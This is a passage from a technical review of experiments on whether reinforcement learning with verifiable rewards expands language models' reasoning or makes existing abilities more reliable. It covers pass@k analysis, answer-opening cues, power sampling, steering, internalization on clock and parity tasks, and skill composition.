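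At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, whether models finished accounted for 82 per cent of the change. Giving the base models more tokens closed much of the gap with the trained models. On problems where training had helped models finish and score higher at 4,000 tokens, the trained models averaged 0.68 and the base models 0.44, but the base models reached 0.80 with 64,000 tokens. On problems chosen the same way at 8,000 tokens, more tokens raised the base models' average from 0.38 to 0.59, still below the trained models' 0.65.

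In sixteen of the twenty pairs, the base model already finished nearly all its answers within the limit used in training. Reliability on physics problems rose in all sixteen, by about 3 points on average. Reach never exceeded 2.1 points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems.

With only eight attempts per problem, it is essential to subtract the number of problems that only the base model solved from the number that only the trained model solved. Two identical models, each with a 10 per cent chance of solving any problem on each attempt, would each fail all eight attempts on about 43 per cent of problems. By chance alone, about a quarter of the problems would seem solvable only by the first model, and another quarter only by the second. In Yang's physics data, the trained models solved 128 problems that their base models finished and got wrong on all eight attempts. The reverse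 happened on 153 problems.

Yang then checked 144 problems that only a trained model had solved. The base models got 56 more attempts at each of 121 of these problems and solved 87. Of the remaining 34, 22 no longer showed a clear difference when both models answered again, nine differed only in the form of the answer, and three held up as solved only by the trained model. The base models got no extra attempts at the other 23 problems, two of which also held up on reading. In total, five of the 144 problems held up, or 3.5 per cent.

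Yang's definition makes it hard for a gain to count as reach. If the base model never solves a problem but leaves even one of its eight answers unfinished, the trained model's success counts as finishing or reliability. Such problems accounted for about a tenth of the gain in most pairs, and about a third where the length limit was tight. Even with 64,000 tokens, the base models solved fewer than half of the problems in this group that the trained models got right, so some of this gain could reflect new ability. However, a language model that compared the solutions found the trained model's decisive step somewhere in the base model's attempts in 56 of 57 cases.

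However, a model can write a decisive step without being able to use it. In another check, on problems that the base models sometimes solved, all 26 decisive steps also appeared in the models' failed attempts, but in 17 cases the models did not carry the step through. This is what one would expect if training made an existing ability more reliable.

The best-known claim of expansion comes from *ProRL*. Liu and colleagues reported there in 2025 that much longer RLVR lets a model solve problems on some tasks that its base model cannot. Yang tested a successor, ProRL v2, which had trained for 3,000 steps. It accounted for two of the five wins that held up. It also reliably solved three problems that its base model got wrong eight times, and the reverse never happened. If unfinished problems counted as unsolved, its reach at 8,000 tokens would be 6.7 points, the only result in the study clearly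 above 2. These results give Liu and colleagues some support, but they rest on a handful of problems, and longer training was not associated with greater reach across the models. Part of the disagreement may also come from how far each run moved the network from its starting weights, which pass@k does not measure.

### A few worked solutions

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, report a larger expansion, but with outside help. They first gave a model 256 attempts at each training problem. They then chose ten problems it solved only after dozens of attempts and ten it had just failed to solve, and fine-tuned it on a teacher's worked solutions to these twenty. Finally, they applied RLVR to problems of suitable difficulty. They ran this process three times, testing the model again at the start of each round.

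Across five base models, training with both rewards and worked solutions raised average pass@256 on MATH-500 and two years of the AIME by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The gain matters in practice, but it does not show what rewards can achieve alone, because the worked solutions are hints and should count toward the budget.

About sixty solutions can't contain the answers to hundreds of test problems. The solutions may have taught the models a new method or led them to use one they already had. A tester could distinguish these possibilities by putting a few of the same solutions in the base model's prompt and giving it 256 attempts at each test problem. If it then solved most of them, it probably had the ability already. For AIME, the tester would also need to check the reasoning, because random guessing gives a pass@256 of about 23 per cent.

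### Changing how the answer starts

Researchers can often make a model's good answers more common without training it on rewards. They can use *elicitation*, which means bringing out an ability the model already has by changing its prompt, sampling method or internal activity, or by training it a little.

One of the smallest changes is to choose the first words of the answer. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) made the base model Olmo-3-7B begin its answers with a full stop, two line breaks and the word "Okay", then let it write the rest. Its pass@1 on MATH-500 rose from 42 to 78 per cent, slightly above the 75 per cent of a version trained with RLVR. Beginning with "Alright" raised the score of another base model, Qwen3-14B, from 72 to 87 per cent.

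The openings contain no clue to any problem. To choose one, Wang and colleagues listed 20 openings that the model was already likely to write, tried each on 30 training problems, and kept the one that led to the most consistent answers. They did not need to know which answers were correct. Choosing one opening out of 20 provides less than five bits of information, and they used the same opening for every test.

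"Okay" works because of the model's training data. In one stage of Olmo's training, that word began 83 per cent of the synthetic reasoning examples. Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a sample of this text and retrained the model from an earlier stage. With "Chicken" as the opening word, the retrained model scored 37 per cent on MATH-500, while a model trained on the unedited text scored 2 per cent. Their edits also made "Think duck duck goose" work about as well as "Think step by step".

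RLVR made the effective openings much more likely, but it added little when applied to a model that always began with one. In these runs, most of the gain came from starting answers in a way that led to reasoning the base model could already do.

The opening accounts for less of the gain on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a model with 4 billion weights on 120 AIME problems in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. RLVR had raised the model's pass@1 from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. Making the base model begin with "Alright" raised its score to 13.2 per cent, about a third of the gain from RLVR.

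### Borrowing a few decisions

Zhang and colleagues then had the base model write the answer, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed. They made this substitution at about 4 per cent of positions, which raised pass@1 to 18.4 per cent and recovered 90 per cent of the gain from RLVR. With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5 per cent of the problems, compared with 61.4 per cent for the trained model alone.

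This shows that the base model can write nearly all of a successful solution if something else makes certain choices for it, but not that it could have made those choices itself. The combined answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, so the trained model made roughly 250 decisions in each, which is far more outside help than one opening word. When Zhang and colleagues used the base model's own preferred token at the points of disagreement, after the same opening, the score was only 14.7 per cent. The experiment locates what training changed, but it gives the base model too much help to measure that model's own ability.

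### Favouring whole answers that the model finds likely

A different approach leaves the text alone and changes how the model samples it. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, start from the idea that answers to which a base model gives a high probability are more often correct. If p(y) is the probability of a complete answer y, they try to sample answers in proportion to

> p(y)^α,

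with α greater than 1, so that likely answers become likelier still.

Power sampling differs from lowering the *temperature*, a common setting that makes a model favour its most probable next tokens. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) explains that temperature acts on one token at a time, whereas power sampling acts on whole answers. Suppose a model begins with "A" 60 per cent of the time and then splits evenly among six endings, so each complete answer has a probability of 10 per cent. It begins with "B" the other 40 per cent of the time, and then has only one possible ending. If we raise the first token's probabilities to the fourth power, the model begins with "A" about 84 per cent of the time, because 0.6⁴ is larger than 0.4⁴. If we instead raise the probabilities of whole answers to the fourth power, it begins with "B" about 98 per cent of the time, because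 0.4⁴ is much larger than 6 × 0.1⁴.

A real model has too many possible answers to list, so Karan and Du approximate this distribution. Their program repeatedly rewrites part of an answer and decides whether to keep the new version by comparing the probabilities. This takes more computation than ordinary sampling but needs no training or answer checker. They report that a single answer produced this way was about as accurate as one from a model trained with RLVR, and sometimes more accurate.

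Zhang and colleagues got weaker results. On MATH-500, power sampling raised the pass@1 of three base models by 2.4 to 3.5 points but left them roughly 8 to 12 points below RLVR. One of the models solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once in eight attempts with power sampling and 408 with ordinary sampling, so power sampling made it more reliable without extending the range of problems it solved. The method brought no consistent gain on the AIME.

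The AIME result may partly reflect a failure of the sampler. With power sampling, the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12 to 22 per cent, and more of them ended in repetition. The base model may be able to produce good solutions that this method does not find within 8,192 tokens. Success with power sampling is strong evidence that the ability was already there, because the method uses only the base model's own probabilities, but failure on long problems is much weaker evidence that the ability was missing.

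### Steering the base model

Researchers can also *steer* a model by adding a chosen pattern of values, called a steering vector, to its internal activity while it writes. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) used steering to build a hybrid of a base model and a *thinking model*, one trained to reason at length before answering. The base model writes the text. A classifier built from the thinking model's internal activity selects the kind of reasoning that should come next, and the matching vector pushes the base model towards it.

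If the hybrid performs nearly as well as the thinking model, then the base model could already carry out the individual kinds of reasoning and training mainly taught it when to use them, as Venhoff and colleagues conclude. But the thinking model contributes to the vectors as well as the timing. To make the vectors, the researchers looked for places where the two models disagreed and adjusted the vectors until the base model predicted the thinking model's next token, so some of what the thinking model had learned could enter the hybrid through them. This still gives the base model less help than copying tokens directly would, because the researchers use the same vector for a given kind of reasoning on every problem, and a single vector can hold little information about the solutions to particular problems.

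### Why a failed attempt proves little

Steering can also fail when the base model contains a relevant representation. *Backtracking* means abandoning a line of reasoning and returning to an earlier point. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025), researchers derived a steering vector for backtracking from a base model's activity. Adding the vector reliably made the reasoning model trained from that base backtrack, but not the base model itself.

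The base model's activity contained a pattern related to backtracking that the reasoning model could use, though someone testing only the base model might have missed it. The researchers suggest that the vector may represent a more abstract concept that the two models use differently. Training therefore changed how the model used an existing pattern. Whether that counts as a new ability depends on whether some other prompt or intervention would make the base model backtrack within the budget.

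Other failures have more ordinary causes. Wang and colleagues found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B, perhaps because its training text had not linked any particular opening with reasoning. They also found that inserting the cue "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph of Olmo's answer nearly doubled its accuracy, but inserting it at the third paragraph or later made the model do worse than with no cue.

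Successful elicitation is therefore stronger evidence than failed elicitation. If a base model succeeds after a hint that could not have contained the solution, it had the ability within that budget. If it fails, the tester has shown only that the methods tried did not work. A failure is more informative when the same methods bring out abilities that the tester knows are present. Zhou and Li's final Countdown model would suit this check because it had largely stopped using some solutions that it could still complete. If a tester's usual prompts do not recover those solutions, the failure of the same prompts on a base model is only weak evidence that it lacks an ability.

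### Reporting what remains

A useful report lists each problem that remains unsolved, because an average can hide gains and losses that cancel out. It gives the number of problems solved by both models, by only the base model, by only the trained model, and by neither. It also states how often each model reached an answer within the length limit.

The tester should then have both models attempt again the problems that only one of them solved. Choosing a problem because the base model happened to fail on it favours the trained model, as Yang's check showed, and rereading the old attempts would not correct for this.

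The final claim might read: "The base model solved none of these 12 problems in 1,024 new attempts at each, using the best of 20 openings and up to 16,000 tokens per attempt, so its success rate on any one of them is probably below 0.3 per cent. The trained model solved all 12 on at least half of its attempts, and we read its solutions." This is good evidence that the 12 results are newly reachable within the budget. It does not show whether the trained model draws a new distinction or only combines familiar steps more reliably, since raising the success rate of each step in a ten-step solution from 50 to 95 per cent raises the success rate of the whole solution from about 0.1 to 60 per cent.

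## Behavioural tests that change the problem

A model that solves new problems after training may have gained a faster route, a better way of combining old steps or a new distinction. We can't tell which from a list of the problems it solved, but these explanations imply different results when a tester changes the problem, for example by using unusual inputs, combining familiar skills in new ways or reversing the question. The most useful experiments use invented tasks, and often small networks, because researchers then know what the model had encountered before.

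### Unusual inputs

Suppose a model used to write out its steps and now answers immediately. If training stored a shortcut, the immediate answers should become less reliable on inputs unlike those in training, while writing out the steps should still work. If the model has learned what the training inputs have in common, its immediate answers should stay correct on new inputs that share it.

Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, ran this test on small networks. In *internalization*, a network first carries out a procedure over many steps, and further training changes its weights so that it carries out the same procedure in far fewer. Let h be the original network, P(h) the slow procedure that runs it repeatedly, and h′ the retrained network. Then h′ has internalized P(h) if it takes less time on every input and

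> h′(x) = P(h)(x) for every input x.

The slow procedure may run the network but may not change its weights. Otherwise it could include further training, and far more kinds of learning would count as internalization.

Their main task is like following the hand of a clock with seven hours, numbered 0 to 6. A hand that starts at 5 and moves forward 4 ends at 2. The network receives a starting position and 15, 20 or 25 moves, and must give the final position. The researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models, in three ways. One group saw only the moves and the final position. A second learned to write down the position after every move. A third started the same way as the second, but the researchers then removed the written positions from the training examples one at a time, earliest first, until the network had to answer immediately.

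They ran each set-up from 30 random starting points. Nearly every run either worked well or did no better than guessing, so they counted the runs that got more than 95 per cent of the test answers right. Networks that saw only the final positions failed, while those that wrote every position succeeded on both ordinary and unusual inputs. The networks that had internalised the steps often succeeded on new ordinary sequences, and there were far too many possible sequences for them to have memorised the answers.

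Many fewer of the internalized networks succeeded when Tsilivis and colleagues picked the moves differently, so that the totals were no longer typical. In two runs they show in full, accuracy on these inputs fell as they removed more of the written positions. By their strict definition, which requires agreement on every input, these networks had not fully internalized the procedure.

Someone who updates the hand after each move isn't affected by an unusual total, since on a seven-hour clock they never have to add more than 6 and 6. But a network that added up all 25 moves before finding the remainder after dividing by seven would get almost no practice with a total of 130, because random moves add up to between 55 and 95 about 95 per cent of the time. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that a network with few layers has to combine more than two moves at once and may not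 learn to do this reliably from random sequences.

Unusual inputs may also be harder for any method, so a tester needs to try the slow procedure on them too. In this experiment the slow procedure handled them, which suggests that the shortcut caused the errors. Success on unusual inputs is less informative than failure, because a good shortcut can also handle them, as the stacking rule did.

### What the shortcut computes

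An internalized network might be running the old procedure silently, one step per layer. In that case, 25 moves would need about 25 layers. Tsilivis and colleagues compared networks with roughly the same number of weights arranged in 4, 10 or 25 layers. Wider layers helped more than extra layers, and the 25-layer networks were poorly suited to the task. On some clocks, even a single-layer network could succeed.

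Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, had shown how so few layers can be enough. They define a shortcut as a solution in which the number of layers grows more slowly than the number of steps. On a seven-hour clock, for example, moving forward 4 and then 6 is the same as moving forward 3, wherever the hand starts. A network can therefore merge eight moves in pairs to get four, then two, then one, and apply that one move to the starting position. This takes three rounds of merging instead of eight steps, and 1,024 moves take ten rounds. Liu and colleagues proved that such shortcuts exist for every system with a fixed number of states, including systems in which the order of the moves matters.

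In experiments, transformers learned shortcuts through ordinary training but did badly on unfamiliar inputs, including sequences of new lengths. When trained to write out their steps, they learned the step-by-step solution instead.

These shortcuts differ from the old procedure more than ACT-R's compiled rules do. ACT-R merges the steps a person was already taking, but a transformer can reach the final position without working out where the hand was along the way. So a tester who looks inside the network for the old steps may not find them.

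The difficulty of a task can change too. Tsilivis and colleagues found that the number of hours on a clock made little difference to networks that wrote their steps. But clocks with 11 or 13 hours were harder to internalize than clocks with 14, 15 or 16. They conjecture that this is because 11 and 13 are prime. A ten-hour clock is equivalent to a two-hour clock and a five-hour clock running side by side, but an 11-hour clock cannot be split this way. A 16-hour clock cannot be split this way either, so the explanation seems incomplete.

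Some procedures are much harder to internalize than others. *Masked Self-Distillation* (Kalwar, Palod and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a language model that can answer with or without a long stretch of reasoning, to give, without reasoning, the answers it would give after reading the reasoning. The tasks were school arithmetic from GSM8K and graph colouring, where the model must colour the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour.

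| | GSM8K | Graph colouring |
|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning, before training | 86% (260 tokens) | 29% (1,500 tokens) |
| With reasoning | 94% (2,300 tokens) | 92% (6,000 tokens) |
| After training to internalize all the reasoning | 92% (about 290 tokens) | 12% (70 tokens) |

On graph colouring, the training made the model worse than it had been without reasoning. When the model had to internalize only 30 to 70 per cent of the reasoning, it scored 4 to 5 points higher than the version that reasoned in full. The arithmetic result is less impressive than it looks, because the model already scored 86 per cent and 290 tokens leave plenty of room for written calculations. With 70 tokens on graph colouring, the model probably had little room for anything but the list of colours.

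### A solution that direct training cannot find

Tsilivis and colleagues also prove that internalization can lead a network to a solution that it could not practically have learned directly. Their example is parity. Each input is a row of d bits (zeros and ones). The answer is 1 if a fixed set of k positions contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. The learner has to discover from examples which positions are in the set.

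With 25 bits and 12 secret positions, there are about 5.2 million possible sets of positions. A guess with 11 of the 12 positions right predicts the answer correctly on exactly half of all inputs, the same as a guess with none right. Neural networks learn by small adjustments that reduce their error, and here there is almost nothing to guide those adjustments. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal version of this limit. The limit applies to training by gradual adjustment, but not to every method. A program that solves equations can find the positions quickly if all the example answers are correct.

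Written steps make the puzzle easy. The first step gives the answer for one secret position, the second for two, and so on. Each step adds only one position, so the learner can find the positions one at a time, with at most 25 candidates at each of 12 steps, or 300 in all.

The researchers then remove the steps, starting with the first. At each stage, the network must compute an answer directly from the input. This answer involves one more position than the network could handle before. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a simplified one-layer transformer trained this way learns to answer every input correctly in a single pass. The number of examples needed at each stage grows only roughly as d³, while the number of possible sets of positions can grow exponentially.

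The final network has a compiled shortcut, because it gives the same answers as the written procedure. Yet direct training could not have produced this shortcut when limited to one pass and no written steps. Compiling brought something new within reach, as with the chunks in Rule and Piantadosi's five-symbol mind.

However, the steps count as outside hints, because only someone who knows the secret positions can write them. The researchers also built the distinction between odd and even numbers into the network, so it only had to learn which bits to add. They think this is the main reason the theorem guarantees correct answers on every input, whereas their clock networks failed on unusual ones. The theorem therefore shows that a new result became reachable, but not that a network formed the idea of an odd number.

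Gradually removing the hints also worked in an experiment with an ordinary two-layer network, 25 bits, 12 secret positions and wrong answers in 10 per cent of the examples. Direct training failed. Training on a mixture of examples with different numbers of hints succeeded too, which suggests that the order of removal is not essential.

Huang and colleagues prove a similar result for transformers with several layers. They remove the steps in large blocks, so 16 secret positions need only four stages. Each layer takes over one level of the calculation, first combining pairs, then pairs of pairs. The steps in the clock experiments did not move into successive layers this way, so the form of an internalized procedure depends on the network's design and training.

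### New combinations of known skills

If training stores shortcuts for particular combinations of skills, a model should do well on those combinations and poorly on others. If training teaches it how to combine skills, it should also handle new pairings and longer chains. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, using 25 functions with meaningless names that each change a string of letters. For instance, func_16 removes repeated neighbouring letters, turning "tiheass" into "tiheas".

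The researchers first taught the functions one at a time to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion weights. The model wrote solutions when given the function definitions, and they fine-tuned it on the correct solutions with the definitions removed. They then applied RLVR to problems that combined two functions, such as func_2(func_16(x)). The test problems used functions that the model had learned individually but that were not used in RLVR.

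| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| RLVR on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers to two-function problems | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| RLVR on two-function problems | 64% | 27% |

RLVR on pairs also raised accuracy on four-function problems from 1 to about 15 per cent, so the model had learned something about combining functions that was not tied to the pairs it had practised. But the skill weakened as the number of functions grew. If the 64 per cent on pairs came from applying each function correctly 80 per cent of the time, we would expect 51 per cent with three functions and 41 per cent with four, rather than the 15 per cent observed with four.

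More sampling did not help the starting model catch up on hard problems. On five-function problems, a model that had practised both single functions and pairs led it by 4 percentage points with one attempt and by about 25 with 1,024. The errors also changed. On three-function problems, the starting model ignored the combination more than half of the time. After RLVR on pairs, the model never did, and most of its errors came from applying a single function wrongly.

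Yuan and colleagues then took a model that had learned the basics of the Countdown number puzzle and gave it RLVR on combinations of string functions, but not on Countdown. Its accuracy on Countdown puzzles with three numbers rose from about 17 to 35 per cent. RLVR on single string functions raised it only to about 20 per cent, and a model that had practised combining string functions but knew no Countdown failed completely. Stored shortcuts for pairs of string functions could not have produced the rise to 35 per cent.

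It is less certain that the skill was new to Llama. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) object in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* that a large pretrained model may already have patterns for combining operations, which RLVR could simply strengthen. Llama's training text certainly included nested functions in computer code. The first stage may even have hidden the skill, because it used about 116,000 examples with only one function each. A tester could check by giving the original Llama the definitions and asking it to evaluate nested functions. If it can, the later training probably restored much of an old ability.

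Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, got a different result with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and an invented form of arithmetic. When the model's fine-tuning examples included some two-part problems, RLVR taught it to solve problems with three to five parts. When the examples covered only the separate skills, RLVR brought no improvement. The results may differ because Yuan and colleagues began RLVR with pairs, which their starting model could already sometimes solve, whereas Krishnamurthy and colleagues went straight to longer chains. A model that had never seen a combination may have had no successes on those chains to learn from.

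Other studies also found that practising skills separately is often not enough to learn to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models usually scored above 69 per cent on individual mathematical skills after RLVR but almost always failed on problems that needed two of them together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but training on the separate skills may not improve the combined tasks. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a 4-billion-weight model trained on pairs of linked problems reached 69 per cent accuracy on chains of three problems, compared with 40 per cent for the same model trained on the original problems. Since the model trained on the original problems could already solve many of the chains, much of that gain may be in reliability.

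A problem that combines more skills is usually longer too, so an improvement may only mean that the model copes better with long answers. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) addresses this by comparing the structure of Countdown solutions. The expressions (a + b) × (c − d) and a + (b × (c − d)) both use four numbers and three operations, but the first has two independent halves, while the second is a chain in which each operation uses the result of the previous one. Park and colleagues found that models mastered shallow, balanced structures before deep, unbalanced ones. Even among structures of equal depth, the models continued to struggle with those that had most of their operations on the right. Length alone would not produce these differences. The models also solved puzzles with structures absent from training, which is better evidence of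 recombination than success on longer puzzles.

### Problems the base model never solves

Researchers can also choose a family of problems that the base model always fails, train it on some and test it on others. If RLVR can only reinforce complete solutions that the model already produces, the score should stay at zero. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used a puzzle based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. A factory has only two kinds of working part. One removes a colour from the front of the tape and sends the robot along a path that depends on that colour, and the other adds a colour to the end. The researchers invented a written language for describing factories, so the model could not have seen solutions in it before.

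In one family of problems, the factory had to accept tapes containing a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. The base model, with 4 billion weights, made 128 attempts at each of the 100 test problems and solved none. Given 12,800 failures, its average success rate was probably below about 0.02 per cent.

The model learned nothing from rewards for complete solutions, because it never produced one. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test that a factory passed. Performance improved at first but levelled off after about 100 steps, with almost no complete solutions. When they switched back to rewarding only complete solutions, the model's success rate stayed below 1 per cent for about 450 steps and then suddenly rose to nearly 100 per cent.

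The trained model reliably produces results that the base model could not reach in 128 attempts. The partial credit was outside help, so it should be counted in the budget. The sudden rise is not in itself evidence of a new idea, as Saxe and colleagues' work on simple networks showed. On a harder family of factories, the model never produced a complete solution, even with partial credit.

In a second task, Sun and colleagues tested how far such learning extends by having the model write programs that simulate balls bouncing inside moving or rotating boxes. They trained it on six types of problem separately. It then solved 60–70 per cent of problems in several new combinations, such as a moving box with gravity, where the base model had solved almost none. On harder versions of the practised types, it solved 50–75 per cent of problems at the first level of difficulty, 15–50 per cent at the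 second and under 10 per cent at the third. It solved almost none of the problems with a different kind of motion, such as a ball that repeats the same path forever.

Sun and colleagues suggest that the combinations were easier than those in *OMEGA* because a programmer can often merge two pieces of code without inventing a new method. The model's failures on new kinds of motion fit this explanation, and *OMEGA* also reported near-zero scores on most problems that required a new strategy.

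### Checking every step

A base model that never solves a whole problem may still be able to do every step of it. To find out what training adds then, Abdulsalam and colleagues built a task in which a computer can check each step. They invented rules for replacing a letter with a string, such as b with dff, and trained a small transformer from scratch on random chains of single replacements in both directions. They then used RLVR to teach it to reduce a long string to one letter. The reward depended only on the format and the final letter, so the model could have earned it with invalid steps.

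Suppose the rules allow ae to become c, and bc to become a. The model can then reduce bae to a in two steps, through bc. If it writes "bae becomes a" as one step, it has used what Abdulsalam and colleagues call a *macro*, a valid step that combines several replacements. Its original training contained only single replacements, so the model had no examples of macros to copy.

The problems were made harder by choosing strings that would take more than 256 tokens to reduce one replacement at a time. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the base model solved 10 of 16 problems at the easiest level, 3 and 1 at the next two, and none at the hardest two. After RLVR, the model could solve problems at the hardest levels within 16 attempts.

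The model did so by using macros. Early in training, nearly all its successful steps were single replacements. Macros started to increase after about 5,000 rounds of training, and by about round 12,500 they outnumbered single replacements. By the end, most of the macros it used had already appeared earlier in training. A comparison model fine-tuned on its own correct answers also found some macros but wrote many more invalid steps. Fine-tuning copies everything in a successful answer, including any invalid steps. RLVR also compares successful answers with failed ones, so it discourages steps that are more common in the failures.

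Abdulsalam and colleagues conclude that RLVR does more than make existing solutions more likely, and their results support this at the token limit they tested. But each macro is a compiled shortcut, because it abbreviates steps the base model could already take. The rules were the same throughout, and the hardest problems were hard because of the token limit. Testing the base model with a higher limit would show how many of these problems it could solve without macros.

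The researchers then repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, which had to simplify logical expressions with unfamiliar symbols. After RLVR, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems within 16 attempts at four levels of difficulty that required macros. Before RLVR, it had rarely solved such problems even with 1,024 attempts. The trained model also correctly applied the two macros that training had required in all 42 test cases, which used new variable names.

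Qwen also used a macro that training had never required, correctly simplifying "X or (Y exclusive-or Y)" to X in 7 of 9 cases. An exclusive-or is true when exactly one side is true, so "Y exclusive-or Y" is always false and leaves only X. This is good evidence that the model had not simply memorised strings. However, Qwen's original training text probably included this rule of logic, so the model may have connected the new symbols to what it had already learned.

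### Reversing the question

People who had practised looking for certain letters did worse than beginners when Shiffrin and Schneider swapped the targets and distractors. A similar test for a model keeps the material the same but changes what the model has to find. If training stored a shortcut for the old task, performance on the new one should stay low or get worse, even where the model could work out the answer slowly. A model that can use the same knowledge for both tasks should adapt.

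Krishnamurthy and colleagues invented an arithmetic that allows this kind of comparison. It uses the numbers 0 to 10, each written as a new symbol, and replaces every result with its remainder after division by 11. Written in ordinary digits, a *forward question* might be: start with 7, add 3, add 10 and multiply by 4. The answer is 3. An *inverse question* gives the operations and the result, and asks for the starting number.

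The researchers fine-tuned three copies of their model on both kinds of question. The first copy learned from solutions that worked forwards from the start, even for inverse questions, where the solutions carried the unknown number along as x. The second learned from solutions that worked backwards from the end, and the third from a mixture. The researchers then applied RLVR to longer problems of both kinds and measured accuracy with one attempt.

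| Method in the fine-tuning examples | Forward questions, before and after RLVR | Inverse questions, before and after RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | 97.1% → 99.3% | 10.7% → 11.0% |
| Backwards only | 11.9% → 11.6% | 38.9% → 96.0% |
| Both | 64.3% → 97.1% | 27.1% → 94.1% |

The forwards-only model answered forward questions almost perfectly but did little better on inverse ones than random guessing among 11 numbers, which would be right about 9 per cent of the time, although both kinds of question involve the same operations. It had answered 60 to 65 per cent of the shorter inverse questions correctly, so it did understand the task. RLVR perfected the method suited to forward questions but did not produce the one suited to inverse questions.

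This experiment lacks an important part of Shiffrin and Schneider's. Both questions were present throughout training, so the model never faced the reversal of a rule it had already mastered. Yuan and colleagues' string functions would suit a stricter test. After training, a tester could state in the prompt that func_2 and func_16 have swapped names, then ask for the result of each. A model that relies on a stored link between name and function will tend to give the old answer. The tester should also ask it to describe both functions and work through the swap slowly, since a wrong answer could also mean that it has forgotten a function or misunderstood the instruction.

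A test modelled on Adams and Dickinson's experiment with rats would change the value of the result instead of the rule. Suppose training has rewarded a model for writing the shortest program that passes a set of tests. The tester now says that length no longer matters and asks for the most readable program. If the model goes on shortening its programs, its behaviour no longer depends on the goal the tester has given it. The tester must not correct the model during the test, just as the researchers withheld the food from the rats, because the model could learn from corrections in its prompt. As a control, the tester should give the base model the same request, since it may already have preferred short programs.

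### What the model can learn next

The tests so far measure what a model can do after training. Testers can also train it a little more and see how quickly it improves. A model that fails at a task but masters it after very few examples may have had most of the ability already, while the ability is more likely to be new if the model needs long training.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues' third model is an example of fast learning from hidden competence. At first, it chose at random between working forwards and working backwards. Within about 40 steps of RLVR, it had learned which method suited which question, but it kept getting better at carrying out the methods long afterwards. The researchers know that the model had both methods from the start because they put them there. The other two models, which had one method each, went through the same RLVR and never learned to handle the other kind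 of question.

Speed is hard to interpret without such comparisons, because it also depends on the rewards, the size of each update and how much the new task resembles earlier ones. For example, Sun and colleagues trained a model on some basic factory puzzles and then on one of two further, about equally difficult families. In one, the factory had to recognise patterns of colours. In the other, it had to treat the colours as the digits of a number and check whether the number was large enough. They then trained both versions of the model on the puzzles about finding a given sequence, which the base model had never solved.

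The version that had practised patterns mastered the new puzzles almost completely, while the version that had practised numbers made little progress. The first version had learned something related that made the puzzles learnable, but a tester who saw only the final stage might conclude that it already knew how to solve them. This difference supports the fifth claim a tester might make, that training has changed what the model can learn from the same evidence.

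Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect in their letter-replacement task. They trained two models on data with about the same proportion of steps that shorten a string, but in one model's data these steps more often came one after another. RLVR later taught that model to use macros, while the other made much less progress. A model needed experience of sequences it could compress, as well as of the single steps.

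A stricter test of later learning is whether the model can pick up a new criterion from a few examples. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes the *inductive bias probe*, in which researchers repeatedly fit a trained network to small artificial datasets and look at how it extends each one to new cases. When the examples fit more than one rule, the rule a learner adopts shows which distinctions guide its guesses, as with ID3's choice between colour and size.

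A network that predicts the positions of planets may have learned Newton's laws or only the shapes of orbits. If it has learned the laws, then after it sees a few examples of a related quantity, its predictions for new cases should fit Newtonian mechanics. A network that knows only the shapes of orbits may fit the same examples equally well but make different predictions for new cases.

The tester should also run the probe on the base model, because training did not add a preference that was already there. How the tester fits the network to the examples matters too, since a large update could overwrite what the network had learned and a very small one might not teach it the new task. A control task that uses a criterion the network is known to have learned can help the tester tell whether a failure comes from a poor fitting method or a missing distinction.

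## Measuring how far training moved the network

Researchers can measure how far training moved a network by comparing its weights before and after. If a tiny change to the weights produces the whole improvement, training had little room to build new features, so the improved model probably relies on features it already had. A larger change can seem to support the same conclusion if it is nearly *linear*, meaning that each weight's change affects the output separately and the effects add up.

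### Lazy training and feature learning

Consider a network with only two weights, u and v, which multiplies its input by u and then by v. For an input of 1, the output is u × v. Suppose both weights start at 10 and training raises each by 0.1. Raising either weight alone would add 1 to the output, so we would predict a rise from 100 to 102. The true output is 102.01. Now suppose both weights start at 0.1 and training raises them to 1. If we add the separate effects, we predict an output of 0.19, but the true output is 1. Most of the rise comes from the two changes acting together, because v now multiplies a signal that u has made ten times stronger.

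The same prediction works for a network of any size. If θ₀ stands for the starting weights, θ for the trained weights and f(x; θ) for the output on input x, the *first-order approximation* is

> f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

The gradient ∇f at the start of training lists how strongly the output responds to a small change in each weight. The formula multiplies each weight's actual change by its entry in the gradient and adds up the results.

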